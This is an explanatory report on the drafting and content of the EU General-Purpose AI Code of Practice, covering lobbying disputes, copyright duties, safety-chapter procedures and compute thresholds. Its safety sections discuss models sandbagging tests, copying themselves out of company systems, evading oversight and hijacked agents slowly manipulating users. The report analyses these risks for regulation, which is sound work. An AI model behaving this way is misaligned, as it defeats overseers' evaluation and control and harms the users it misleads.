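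Google and Microsoft objected that such rules would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". The unsigned industry paper asked the chairs to limit the duties on opt-outs and dataset purchases to "reasonable efforts", and the March draft used that phrase more widely. Due diligence on datasets became reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and a ban on infringing uses of the model became reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. Corporate Europe Observatory presents this as a concession to the companies, which is fair when the March draft is compared with the December draft. The duties were weakened less relative to the November draft, which had already limited both to what was reasonable.

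Rights holders were still angry. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council said of the developers, "they never asked, and now we have to prove they used it." Börsenverein (2025), the German association of publishers and booksellers, argued that the draft decided questions the courts had not yet settled, and did so at authors' expense. It wanted the Code to name those questions instead. It also warned that companies could follow the Code in full and still lose a private lawsuit, since compliance with the AI Act is no defence against an infringement claim.

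The non-profit Open Future argued that the March draft also did not cover many kinds of data collection, including the download of pirated books. Meta had used LibGen, a database of 7.5 million pirated books, to train its Llama 3 model.

The final chapter strengthens some protections for rights holders and weakens others. According to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies must not bypass paywalls and must keep their crawlers away from sites known for infringement, which the EU will list. They must also accept complaints, which the November draft only encouraged. The chapter drops the earlier measure on third-party datasets. Boniface de Champris of the Computer & Communications Industry Association Europe, which represents technology companies, objected that the rules on complaints and opt-outs had become worse. Brando Benifei,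 who had negotiated the Act for Parliament, considered the copyright provisions a success.

### Who had access to the chairs

Corporate Europe Observatory mainly criticised the process for giving large companies "structural advantages". By its count, 15 of the companies listed for the provider workshops, nearly half, were American, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. About 350 other organisations had no access to those workshops. In the working groups, their members submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted on which ones the chairs should answer. They could not unmute themselves or post comments, but could react to speakers with emojis.

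Sources told the investigators that participants never received the minutes of the provider workshops, although organisers had promised them. The March draft arrived almost a month late and without notice. Civil society got its own workshop only after that draft. By then, according to Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, the organisers were telling participants that only minor changes were still possible.

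In a January 2025 meeting with the Commission, Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. In *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, Kroet (2025) reports Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier's response that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had engaged "through the same channels". The second claim seems to conflict with the Commission's own description of dedicated workshops for providers.

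The workshops are easier to defend than the missing minutes. A code that no provider could apply would be useless, and Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, since the AI Act had not required the Office to include civil society. But without the minutes, the other participants could not answer arguments that the companies had made in private.

Some participants left the process. Eunews reported that Reporters Without Borders withdrew on 2 April, citing industry's "exorbitant weight" and a lack of guarantees for the right to information. Others stayed because they feared the text would be even weaker without them. One civil society representative told the investigators that taking part let the authorities "rubber stamp" the result, but that leaving might lower the minimum requirements.

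Campaigners also questioned the independence of the consultants who helped the Office run the process, a consortium of the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Wavestone was helping French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and had won a Microsoft partner award. Accenture, which owns Intellera, works with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the think tank's paying members included all the largest technology companies. In June 2025, Kroet reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions.

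Insiders said that the consultants prepared meetings, handled communications and reviewed or summarised written comments. The consultants did not write the Code, but their work on the comments could influence a draft because the chairs had hundreds of submissions to read. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they might still be a political problem.

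The most specific complaint came on 30 June, when Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of holding bilateral meetings with a few leading American companies and giving them exclusive access to the latest text. After the Code was published, Benifei and four other members of Parliament wrote to the Commission that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while Parliament had not been consulted on significant changes to it. They said late deletions had removed elements of public transparency and weakened the assessment and mitigation of risks.

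### American pressure and the missed deadline

The companies' strongest leverage was that they could refuse to sign. In early 2025 Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. Twelve associations from Europe's digital sector wrote that the March draft was "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step", according to Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*. Virkkunen had promised at the AI summit in Paris in February that the Code would not create "any extra burden".

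The Commission confirmed in late April that the US Mission to the EU had also sent it a letter objecting to the Code. Bloomberg reported that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed the Commission to pause the implementation of the Act. In February, President Trump had threatened tariffs against governments that taxed or fined American technology companies. The Commission did not pause the Act, and that summer it also rejected a call from European industry to delay it.

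The chairs missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025, and the AI Office told participants to expect the text "ahead of August". The delay had no immediate legal effect, but companies lost more than two months of preparation time. In early May an EU official said that American companies were still engaged in the process, and Kroet reported that the Commission would look at which companies intended to sign. This was reasonable for a voluntary code, but it also showed companies that their reluctance mattered.

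The Commission published the Code on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began to apply. In a statement reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" and called the result the best framework of its kind in the world. Benifei and Michael McNamara, the co-chairs of Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the Code that day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code*. Both also signed the letter about the late deletions. Benifei told Andrews that providers had obtained important concessions, "so there's no excuse not to uphold the Code".

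### The finding that the Code is adequate

Article 56 requires the AI Office and the AI Board to assess whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55. On 1 August 2025, the day before those duties took effect, the Commission published an opinion that the Code of Practice does, and the Board reached the same conclusion in a separate assessment (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*).

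The finding lets providers that sign the Code rely on it to show that they meet their duties. It also removed the Commission's ground under the Act for imposing common rules instead. *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, CADE's summary of the opinion, notes that the finding did not make the Code binding.

The finding concerns the text of the Code and does not certify any company. Signatories acknowledge in the Code that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, so the AI Office can still find that a signatory has broken the law.

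Under Article 56, the Commission gives a code general validity by approving it in an implementing act, a formal legal measure. The Commission's timeline listed this as a separate, optional step after the assessment, and the opinion of 1 August was not such an act. *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force*, a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, nevertheless attributes "general validity" to the Code because of the endorsement.

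## What the final Code of Practice requires

According to the European Commission, any provider can use the final Code's transparency and copyright chapters, which contain one commitment each, to show that it complies with Article 53. The other ten commitments are in the Safety and Security chapter, which is relevant only to the few companies whose models carry systemic risk.

### Transparency and copyright

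A signatory must record all the information listed in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* by the day it places a model on the market. Crosses on the form show which items are meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for the companies that build on the model. The AI Office and national authorities receive their items only when the AI Office requests them. The AI Office must state the legal basis and purpose of its request and may ask only for what it strictly needs.

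The *Transparency Chapter* sets a deadline that Article 53 lacks. When a company building on a model asks for further information that it needs to understand the model or meet its own legal duties, the signatory must normally answer within 14 days. A company that becomes a provider by fine-tuning someone else's model has to document only its own changes. This summary uses the web copy of the chapter published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

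The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter* (2025) requires signatories to set out their copyright policy in a single document and make staff responsible for carrying it out. Their crawlers must obey robots.txt and other widely adopted machine-readable signals, such as metadata attached to an image. Signatories must also publish which crawlers they use and let rights holders sign up for automatic notice of changes. To limit infringing output, they must have technical safeguards against reproducing protected training content and ban infringing uses in their terms of use.

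These rules cover only crawlers that the signatory runs or has others run for it. For material that third parties scraped independently, the chapter notes only that copyright law still applies. Signatories must keep their crawlers off pirate sites only where courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised the sites as persistent, commercial-scale infringers. Following the chapter does not amount to compliance with copyright law, as the German publishers had warned.

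### The safety chapter, step by step

The safety chapter centers on two documents, a Safety and Security Framework that describes how a company manages systemic risk in general and a Model Report that applies the framework to a particular model. In July 2025, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them.

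The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires a company's Framework to state when the company will run lighter tests during training, how it decides whether a risk is acceptable, and which safeguards each level of risk calls for. The Framework must also estimate when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of its models has reached so far. If governments or other outsiders influence the company's decisions to go ahead with a model, the Framework must describe how.

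The company then identifies the risks of the model. It must always assess four:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, including help for people who could not otherwise make such weapons;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks that the model makes possible or easier;
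- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The chapter lists many examples of other risks, such as threats to critical infrastructure and the concentration of power, and the company decides which meet the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The analysis starts with scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm. The company collects evidence that does not depend on its own model, such as past incidents and expert interviews, and then tests the model. Testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as the attackers in the scenario could, and must guard against the model recognising a test and deliberately doing badly. Finally, the company estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a probability or a word such as "moderate".

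The company next decides whether the risks are acceptable. For each of the four mandatory risks, it must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not yet reached. It must also add a safety margin, because tests may miss something, the model may improve later and users may get around the safeguards. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, it may not proceed. It has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, or add safeguards, and then assess the risk again.

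This rule also covers a model's development and its use inside the company. The 2024 Act does not make clear what a provider owes the regulator for a model it is still testing, and signatories have accepted obligations that go beyond the Act's plain wording. However, the Model Report is due only when a model reaches the market, so the AI Office may receive no report on a model that stays in-house.

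The chapter lets companies choose their own safeguards. Its examples include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests and admitting only vetted users at first. The safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to bypass them, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions.

The rules on theft are more specific and protect a model's parameters, the numbers produced by training that let anyone who copies them run the model. The company must plan for attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and existing attack infrastructure, but no inside access. It must also guard against insiders, which include AI models because a model might copy itself out of the company's systems. It needs to plan for attacks by a foreign intelligence service only if it expects them. The appendix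 lists measures such as encryption, a register of every device that stores the parameters and a check, at least every six months, of who has access. A company can replace these with others that achieve the same aim. Models less capable than one that anybody can already download are exempt, so more of a company's older models will become exempt as freely available ones improve.

The Model Report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under which foreseeable conditions they would no longer be. It contains all relevant test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test, so that the AI Office can judge the results for itself. The company must also describe how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It publishes only a summary, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

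The chapter also commits signatories to assign responsibility for systemic risk within the company. A signatory meets this commitment if, for example, a board committee oversees the risk, executives such as the head of research manage it, and another executive, who is not in charge of research or products, monitors their work. Internal auditors then check the whole arrangement. Signatories must also promote a healthy attitude to risk, for instance by not punishing staff who report dangers to the authorities. A separate commitment covers reporting serious incidents.

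### Outside evaluation and its exceptions

Besides running its own tests, a signatory must have independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management, and if the company does not control its conclusions. The definition is unclear on whether a fee for the evaluation itself can create such dependence. Evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and must protect confidential information.

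Depending on the risk, the company must give evaluators the model's written reasoning, its internal activations and a version with the fewest safeguards, which shows what the model could do if someone removed its restrictions. Under the chapter, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. The company may not analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. It must explain in the Model Report whether and how their findings influenced its decision, but does not have to follow them.

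The first of two exceptions applies if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for the risk in question. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the risk to arise, the new model must not score higher on relevant short benchmarks except for insignificant differences, and the company must know of no other reason why it would be more dangerous. The reference model can be one that never went through the Code's assessment, if it was released before the chapter appeared in July 2025 and the company knows it well enough and has no reason to consider its risks unacceptable. This exception matters less with each new generation, because a leading model in 2026 is very likely to score higher than anything from early 2025.

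The second exception applies if the company searches early and still finds no qualified evaluator. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an additional uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. The chapter does not specify how much the company must offer to pay, which leaves some room for a half-hearted search. A company that uses either exception must justify it in the Model Report but does not need permission beforehand.

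After release, the company must also give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with few safeguards, unless the first exception applies. It cannot normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 working days and may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, three of them Chinese, with the Code's rules on testing before release, so the Code is already a point of comparison for companies that did not sign it.

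### An example from training to release

Suppose a fictional company, Varde, signs all three chapters and starts training a model on 4 January 2027. It plans to use 3 × 10^25 operations, so it knows from the first day that the model will cross the threshold for systemic risk.

| Date | What Varde does | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Notifies the Commission | Two weeks after learning that the model will cross the threshold (Article 52) |
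| 15 February | Approves its Framework | Four weeks after the notification, and at least two weeks before release |
| 22 February | Gives the AI Office the full Framework | Five working days after approval |
| February to May | Runs lighter tests during training | At the points set in its own Framework |
| June | Holds a public call for outside evaluators | Early search; 20 working days is the Code's example |
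| July and August | Completes the full risk assessment | Before release |
| 1 September | Releases the model, with the Model Report, model documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary ready | Day of release |
| 22 September | Submits the full Model Report, if it was allowed to be late | 15 working days after release |
| 1 March 2028 | Updates the Model Report | Every six months for its most capable models |
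| 1 September 2028 | Reviews the Framework | At least every 12 months from release |

Varde can submit the Model Report late only if the AI Office considers Varde to be acting in good faith. Even then, it must send an interim report without delay, with its reasons for going ahead. It can skip the six-month update if the model has not changed or if a more capable one is due within a month. But if Varde deliberately changes the model in a way that undermines its case for safety, it must complete a new assessment before the change goes live.

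The Framework is the hardest document to write. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, draws mainly on the Code to show what one might look like for a hypothetical developer.

In this example, Varde's Framework has three tiers for cyber offence. A model in the lowest tier can help a skilled attacker with routine tasks. One in the middle tier can break into a small, weakly defended network by itself, and one in the highest can do the same to a well-defended network. In spring, Varde tests its model and places it in the lowest tier. In July, outside evaluators with better tools get the model to break into the small network, which puts it in the middle tier. The Framework requires output monitoring and restricted access for that tier, so Varde adds both, checks whether they withstand attack and repeats the assessment. It releases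 the model to vetted users on 1 September.

The AI Office receives the Model Report on the same day and has not had to approve anything. But it has had the three tiers since February and could have objected to them long before the release. If Varde had defined the middle tier as a break-in to a well-defended network, the same test results would have required no additional safeguards.

### Whether companies write their own standard

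The main objection to the chapter is that a company sets the standard by which it then judges its own model, as Varde's choice of tiers illustrates.

| Subject | Fixed by the Code | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Four that every signatory must assess | Whether any other risk is systemic |
| Testing | Outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Choice of tests and evaluators, and whether an exception applies |
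| Acceptable risk | Measurable tiers and a safety margin | Where the tiers lie and how large the margin is |
| Safeguards | Must withstand attempts to bypass them | Which ones to use |
| Theft | A minimum level of attacker | Whether to plan for stronger ones |
| Reporting | Contents and deadlines | How much the public needs to know |

The Code's chapter tells companies to choose "appropriate" or "state of the art" measures and to justify their choice. In *Regulating AI Agents*, a legal study of how the Act applies to AI that acts by itself, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) say this flexibility is useful because it lets practice adapt. However, they expect companies to interpret these terms differently and enforcement to become harder.

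The AI Office does not have to accept a company's judgement, since one of the Code's stated objectives is to let the Office assess the companies that rely on the Code. A company therefore has to defend its tiers to a regulator that has its unredacted Framework and samples of its raw test data, and can ask for more. Since August 2026 the Office has also had formal powers, which the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* lists as requests for information, access to models and recalls.

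This reply is convincing where an outside standard exists. If Varde had relied on outdated tests, the AI Office could point to better ones, because the chapter requires at least the state of the art. No comparable standard exists for how much help with a cyberattack is too much. The Office can compare the companies' Frameworks and challenge one whose tiers are much laxer than the others'. But comparison will not help if all the leading companies set equally lax tiers, and the chapter defines "best practice" as whatever providers of such models accept as best. The Office would then have to argue from the Act's general duty to mitigate systemic risks, without a number to rely on.

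The Office could address this without rewriting the Code. Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with the Office's guidance, so the Office could publish where it thinks the tiers for, say, biological weapons should lie. Companies would probably resist, but they would have to respond to a specific position. Publishing guidance would be more predictable and need fewer staff than disputes with individual companies after release.

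The chairs who wrote the chapter thought the text would not be enough. In their statement at the start of the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they asked the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. A year later the unit had 38. They also wanted a way for employees to report problems to the AI Office anonymously. This would be especially useful for thresholds, since staff may know that a company moved a tier because a model was about to reach it. The Code requires the company to explain every change to its Framework, but the company writes that explanation itself.

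### Whether the tests exist

Even a well-chosen tier is useful only if a test can show when a model reaches it. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined how well common benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, cover the dangers named in the Code. They reviewed the public documentation of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and chose five widely used benchmarks, including MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They also included Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by experts. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions.

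There were too many questions to label by hand, so the researchers used a language model. Experts first labelled a sample of 597 questions, marking which of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies from the Code each one tested. The researchers then compared three models' labels with the experts'. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini then labelled the whole collection.

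On average across the benchmarks, 61.6% of the relevant questions tested whether a model states falsehoods as fact, and 31.2% tested whether it performs reliably. A question could count towards both. No question tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research. Only 5 dealt with acting autonomously, 17 with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities, and 31 with offensive hacking.

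The researchers also grouped the labels under the four mandatory risks.

| Risk | Share of questions that count towards it | Questions on the central capability |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 0.4% | 5 on autonomy, none on evading oversight |

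The 88.2% figure for manipulation overstates how well the benchmarks cover that risk. It includes every question on falsehoods and bias, and most of the questions on falsehoods are ordinary MMLU exam questions that a model might answer wrongly. Only about a third of one percent of all the questions test manipulation directly, so the benchmarks cover it hardly better than the other three risks.

The study's selection of benchmarks also exaggerates the gap. Its survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic used tests from SecureBio, a biological security organisation, but these are not among the six benchmarks selected. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that groups such as METR do confidential evaluations for companies, and they make claims only about what developers publicly cite as evidence. Their result is sound within that limit, because no plausible error in Gemini's labelling would turn zero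 questions into adequate coverage.

The Code does not allow companies to rely on question sets alone. It calls for open-ended testing and mentions experiments on how much a model helps people carry out a harmful task. The finding matters more for the first exception to outside evaluation, which depends partly on short benchmarks that must measure the dangerous capability itself. If no good short test exists for a model's ability to evade oversight, a company has little basis for claiming that its new model is no more dangerous in this respect than an old one.

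Some of this has changed since August 2025. The study's list of 13 capabilities and 9 tendencies does not quite match the final Code, which has 14 and 10. The list leaves out capabilities that could seriously and persistently infringe fundamental rights, and it merges two kinds of misalignment. More importantly, leading models now often work as agents, pursuing a goal over many steps and using tools. Exam questions are a poor test of this, so evaluators increasingly give models long tasks in realistic settings. Gardhouse and colleagues describe one such trial, in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and once promised to deliver products in person. In December 2025 an improved version did much better in Anthropic's offices but lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal,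 so testing it only at Anthropic would have been misleading about how it would perform at the newspaper.

### How well the chapter fits agents

Gardhouse and colleagues call the chapter comparatively comprehensive on risk assessment because it combines testing, scenarios, outside evaluators and repeated review. It requires companies to test a model with the tools it is likely to have when deployed, and it lists collusion with other AI systems as a source of risk. A company might therefore have to let an agent handle customer requests for an extended period and watch whether it begins to use unacceptable means to pursue its goal.

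Their criticism concerns what a company does after it has found a problem. Many of the usual safeguards check a single request or answer. For example, a filter can block a chatbot's reply to someone who asks how to build an illegal weapon. But an agent can do harm through a long series of steps that each look innocent. In one of their examples, an attacker takes over an agent that gives people advice on money or health. Over weeks, the agent steers its user by stressing some facts and leaving out others. Every answer still seems helpful, so a filter that checks one message at a time finds nothing to block.

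Restricting access and releasing a model in stages would help more, they argue, because this keeps the most capable agents away from some attackers. But these measures do not control how a customer with access builds the model into an agent or which tools the agent gets. Outside evaluations at set intervals can also miss misuse that develops slowly between them. For loss of control, the chapter offers little concrete guidance and does not discuss emergency stops for agents. Such a stop would work only if someone had foreseen what should trigger it, and it could not undo a payment or restore a deleted file.

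Part of the criticism applies more to the chapter's examples than to its duties. A signatory must use safeguards that are appropriate to the risk, and the options listed in the chapter include monitoring tools and identification for agents. If a signatory finds that its filters miss slow manipulation by an agent, it cannot defend them on the grounds that the Code mentions filters. It must also monitor the model within its own products after release, which gives it some chance of noticing a pattern that no single message reveals.

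The criticism is harder to answer for agents that other companies build. The chapter binds the provider of the model, who cannot foresee every combination of tools and permissions that customers will choose. The provider could require customers to use certain controls when running agents, and the chapter's general wording would support this, but no measure in it requires the provider to do so. The AI Office could recommend such a condition in guidance, or the chapter could require it after the Code's next review.

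## Which models the rules cover and what must be published about training data

A company needs to know whether the Act's rules for models apply to it before it can use the Code of Practice, but the 2024 text leaves this partly open. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of tasks, but gives no way to measure either. The European Commission addressed this in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Six days later, it published the template that providers must use for the training-data summary.

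The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them, so a company that reads the Act differently must be ready to defend its reading in court.

### The test for a general-purpose model

A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The threshold is based on Recital 98 of the Act, under which a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data should count as general. Training compute depends on both, and for many language models it is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (word fragments). Training a model with 1.54 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens therefore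 takes about 1.7 × 10^23 operations.

The Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22 operations, according to the law firm Orrick's comparison of the two versions, *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the threshold because the examples below 10^23 were mostly research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover. One of the eight models in the final annex still falls below 10^23, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, or 7.5 × 10^22 operations. Recital 98 seems to include this model, so the Commission's threshold is slightly stricter than the recital suggests.

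The test is only a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets it but is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing. A model below the threshold is covered if it is unusually versatile for its size.

The model must also reach the EU market. It does so if it is released for download, through a programming interface or inside a chatbot. Internal use also counts if the process that uses the model is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. This might cover an AI company that relies on an unreleased model to build the products it sells in Europe, although the Commission does not give that example. A developer outside the EU also counts as the provider if a customer builds its model into a product and sells that product in Europe. If the developer clearly rules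 out use in the EU, the customer becomes the provider instead and must document the model.

### Modifying someone else's model

Most European companies that work with these models adapt an existing one. The Act's preamble recognises that a modified model can be a new model, but the Act does not specify when. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model becomes its provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Companies that make small changes "should not be unduly burdened", a Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

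Suppose a bank adapts the model made by Varde, the fictional company from the Code example, which took 3 × 10^25 operations to train. The bank becomes a provider only if its changes use more than a third of that, or 10^25 operations, which is also the threshold for the systemic-risk tier. If Varde keeps its figure secret and the bank cannot estimate it, the bank has to use a third of the systemic-risk threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24, so its limit is three times lower. If the original model is not in the systemic-risk tier, the fallback is a third of 10^23.

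If a company changes a model enough to become the provider of the modified version, its copyright policy and training-data summary have to cover only the data it added. If the original model carries systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties.

The Commission made the test relative because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. It concedes that few modifications cross the line today and calls the rule forward-looking. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification changes the risk. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the original compute. That could well be a significant change in systemic risk, which is the Commission's own criterion, but it would not meet the indicative test. The guidelines partly justify the one-third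 rule by arguing that the original provider cannot foresee the effect of such large changes. This implies that the provider has to foresee the effect of smaller ones. For a downloadable model, it must do so before release, because afterwards it cannot control what people do with the copies.

### What counts as open source

Under the guidelines, the Act's open-source exemption applies only to models whose licences let anyone obtain, use, modify and pass them on. Licences limited to research or non-commercial use do not qualify, and neither do licences that require further permission above a certain number of users, as those for Meta's Llama models have done. Developers may still prohibit uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, provided the terms are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

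To keep the exemption, the developer must publish the model's parameters, its architecture and information on how to use it, and cannot make money from access to the model. It can sell optional support or a premium version, but it cannot charge companies for commercial use or offer the model only on its own website alongside paid advertising. Requiring users' personal data also counts as payment, unless the developer needs the data purely for security.

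Developers of exempt open-source models must still have a copyright policy and publish a training-data summary, because releasing a model openly does not reveal what it was trained on. The Commission reads the exemption strictly, but most of that strictness comes from Article 53 itself, which lists the four freedoms a licence must grant.

### Counting towards 10^25

Providers must count compute more carefully for the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations. A provider must estimate its total before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, it has two weeks to notify the Commission. Otherwise, it must keep monitoring its compute use. It may choose its own method as long as it believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25.

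The compute count includes everything that adds to the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and generating non-public synthetic training data. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the compute for all 100. It can leave out safety tests, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models that score the main model's answers.

The count can also leave out the training of a "parent" model in distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. This is the most important omission, because a company could train a parent with 5 × 10^25 operations and use it to teach a smaller model with 4 × 10^24. By the count alone, the smaller model would stay out of the top tier, although much of its ability comes from the parent. If the same company made both, the Commission might still treat them as one model, since it regards a provider's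 later development work as part of the original model's lifecycle. That reasoning would not apply to a company that distils a competitor's model.

A provider above the threshold can argue that its model does not belong in the tier, for instance by submitting benchmark results that show it is less capable than the leading models. It cannot rely on its safeguards, because the Commission considers a risk that needs safeguards to still be a risk. The provider's duties continue to apply after it makes the argument. If the Commission accepts the argument, the model leaves the tier, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

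The Act reserves the tier for models whose capabilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models", a level the Commission reads as changing over time. A model that was impressive in 2023 can therefore leave the tier because others have overtaken it. This is reasonable for a small European developer whose model crosses 10^25 FLOP years after the leaders did. It is less reassuring for harmful abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, which remain dangerous when better models appear.

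### How quickly the threshold ages

Developers need less compute every year to reach the same level of performance. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put many benchmarks on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same tests. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, faster than earlier studies had found. At that rate, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^25 operations shrinks as follows.

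| Time since the original model | Operations needed to match it |
|---|---|
| One year | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10^23 |
| Three years | 4.6 × 10^22 |

After two years, the matching model is a factor of 36 below the systemic-risk threshold. After about two years and seven months, it would fall below 10^23 and no longer meet the indicative test for a general-purpose model. The Commission could still treat it as general-purpose because of what it can do, but it would not be presumed to carry systemic risk. The calculation assumes that the average rate holds for three years and for every kind of ability, which nobody can know. Even at half the speed, a fixed threshold would be badly out of date within a few years.

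In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Outsiders had typically estimated more. In many cases Anthropic used "considerably less", according to a passage quoted by the LessWrong user backslashN in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), who adds that the figure includes the later stages of training.

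This does not mean that any Claude model escapes the EU's presumption of systemic risk, since the EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of 10^26. But it does show that the Commission has little room to raise the threshold. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, it would no longer presume systemic risk for most of the Claude models released in 2026. And if efficiency improved sixfold each year, a competitor could match a model trained with 10^26 operations using less than 10^25 after about 15 months.

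Kaplan was responding to a November proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. Loss measures the result of training, so more efficient methods would not undermine a limit based on it the way they undermine a compute threshold. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. The EU's count of operations includes that stage.

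### The powers held in reserve

The legislators expected the threshold to become outdated. The Commission can designate a model below it as carrying systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The duties then apply as soon as the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest. The Commission can also change the threshold, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, which it adopts itself under powers granted by the law. The Commission has acknowledged that it "must adjust this threshold when necessary".

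The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025, but it does not seem to have officially announced a designation or a new threshold by early December 2026. The Scientific Panel, whose alerts can prompt a designation, gained its members only in June 2026. The Commission's account of the panel's November meeting, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, mentions questions to OpenAI and Anthropic but no alert.

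The Commission has been discussing a new threshold for more than a year. In July 2025 it planned to brief the member states that September (Bertuzzi 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare their own companies, and Yoshua Bengio, who had chaired one of the Code's working groups, also supported a revision. By February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the threshold but not work on the criteria for systemic risk (LexisNexis 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). Two months later the Commission still had not committed to a change, although dozens of models were about to cross the threshold (Bertuzzi 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

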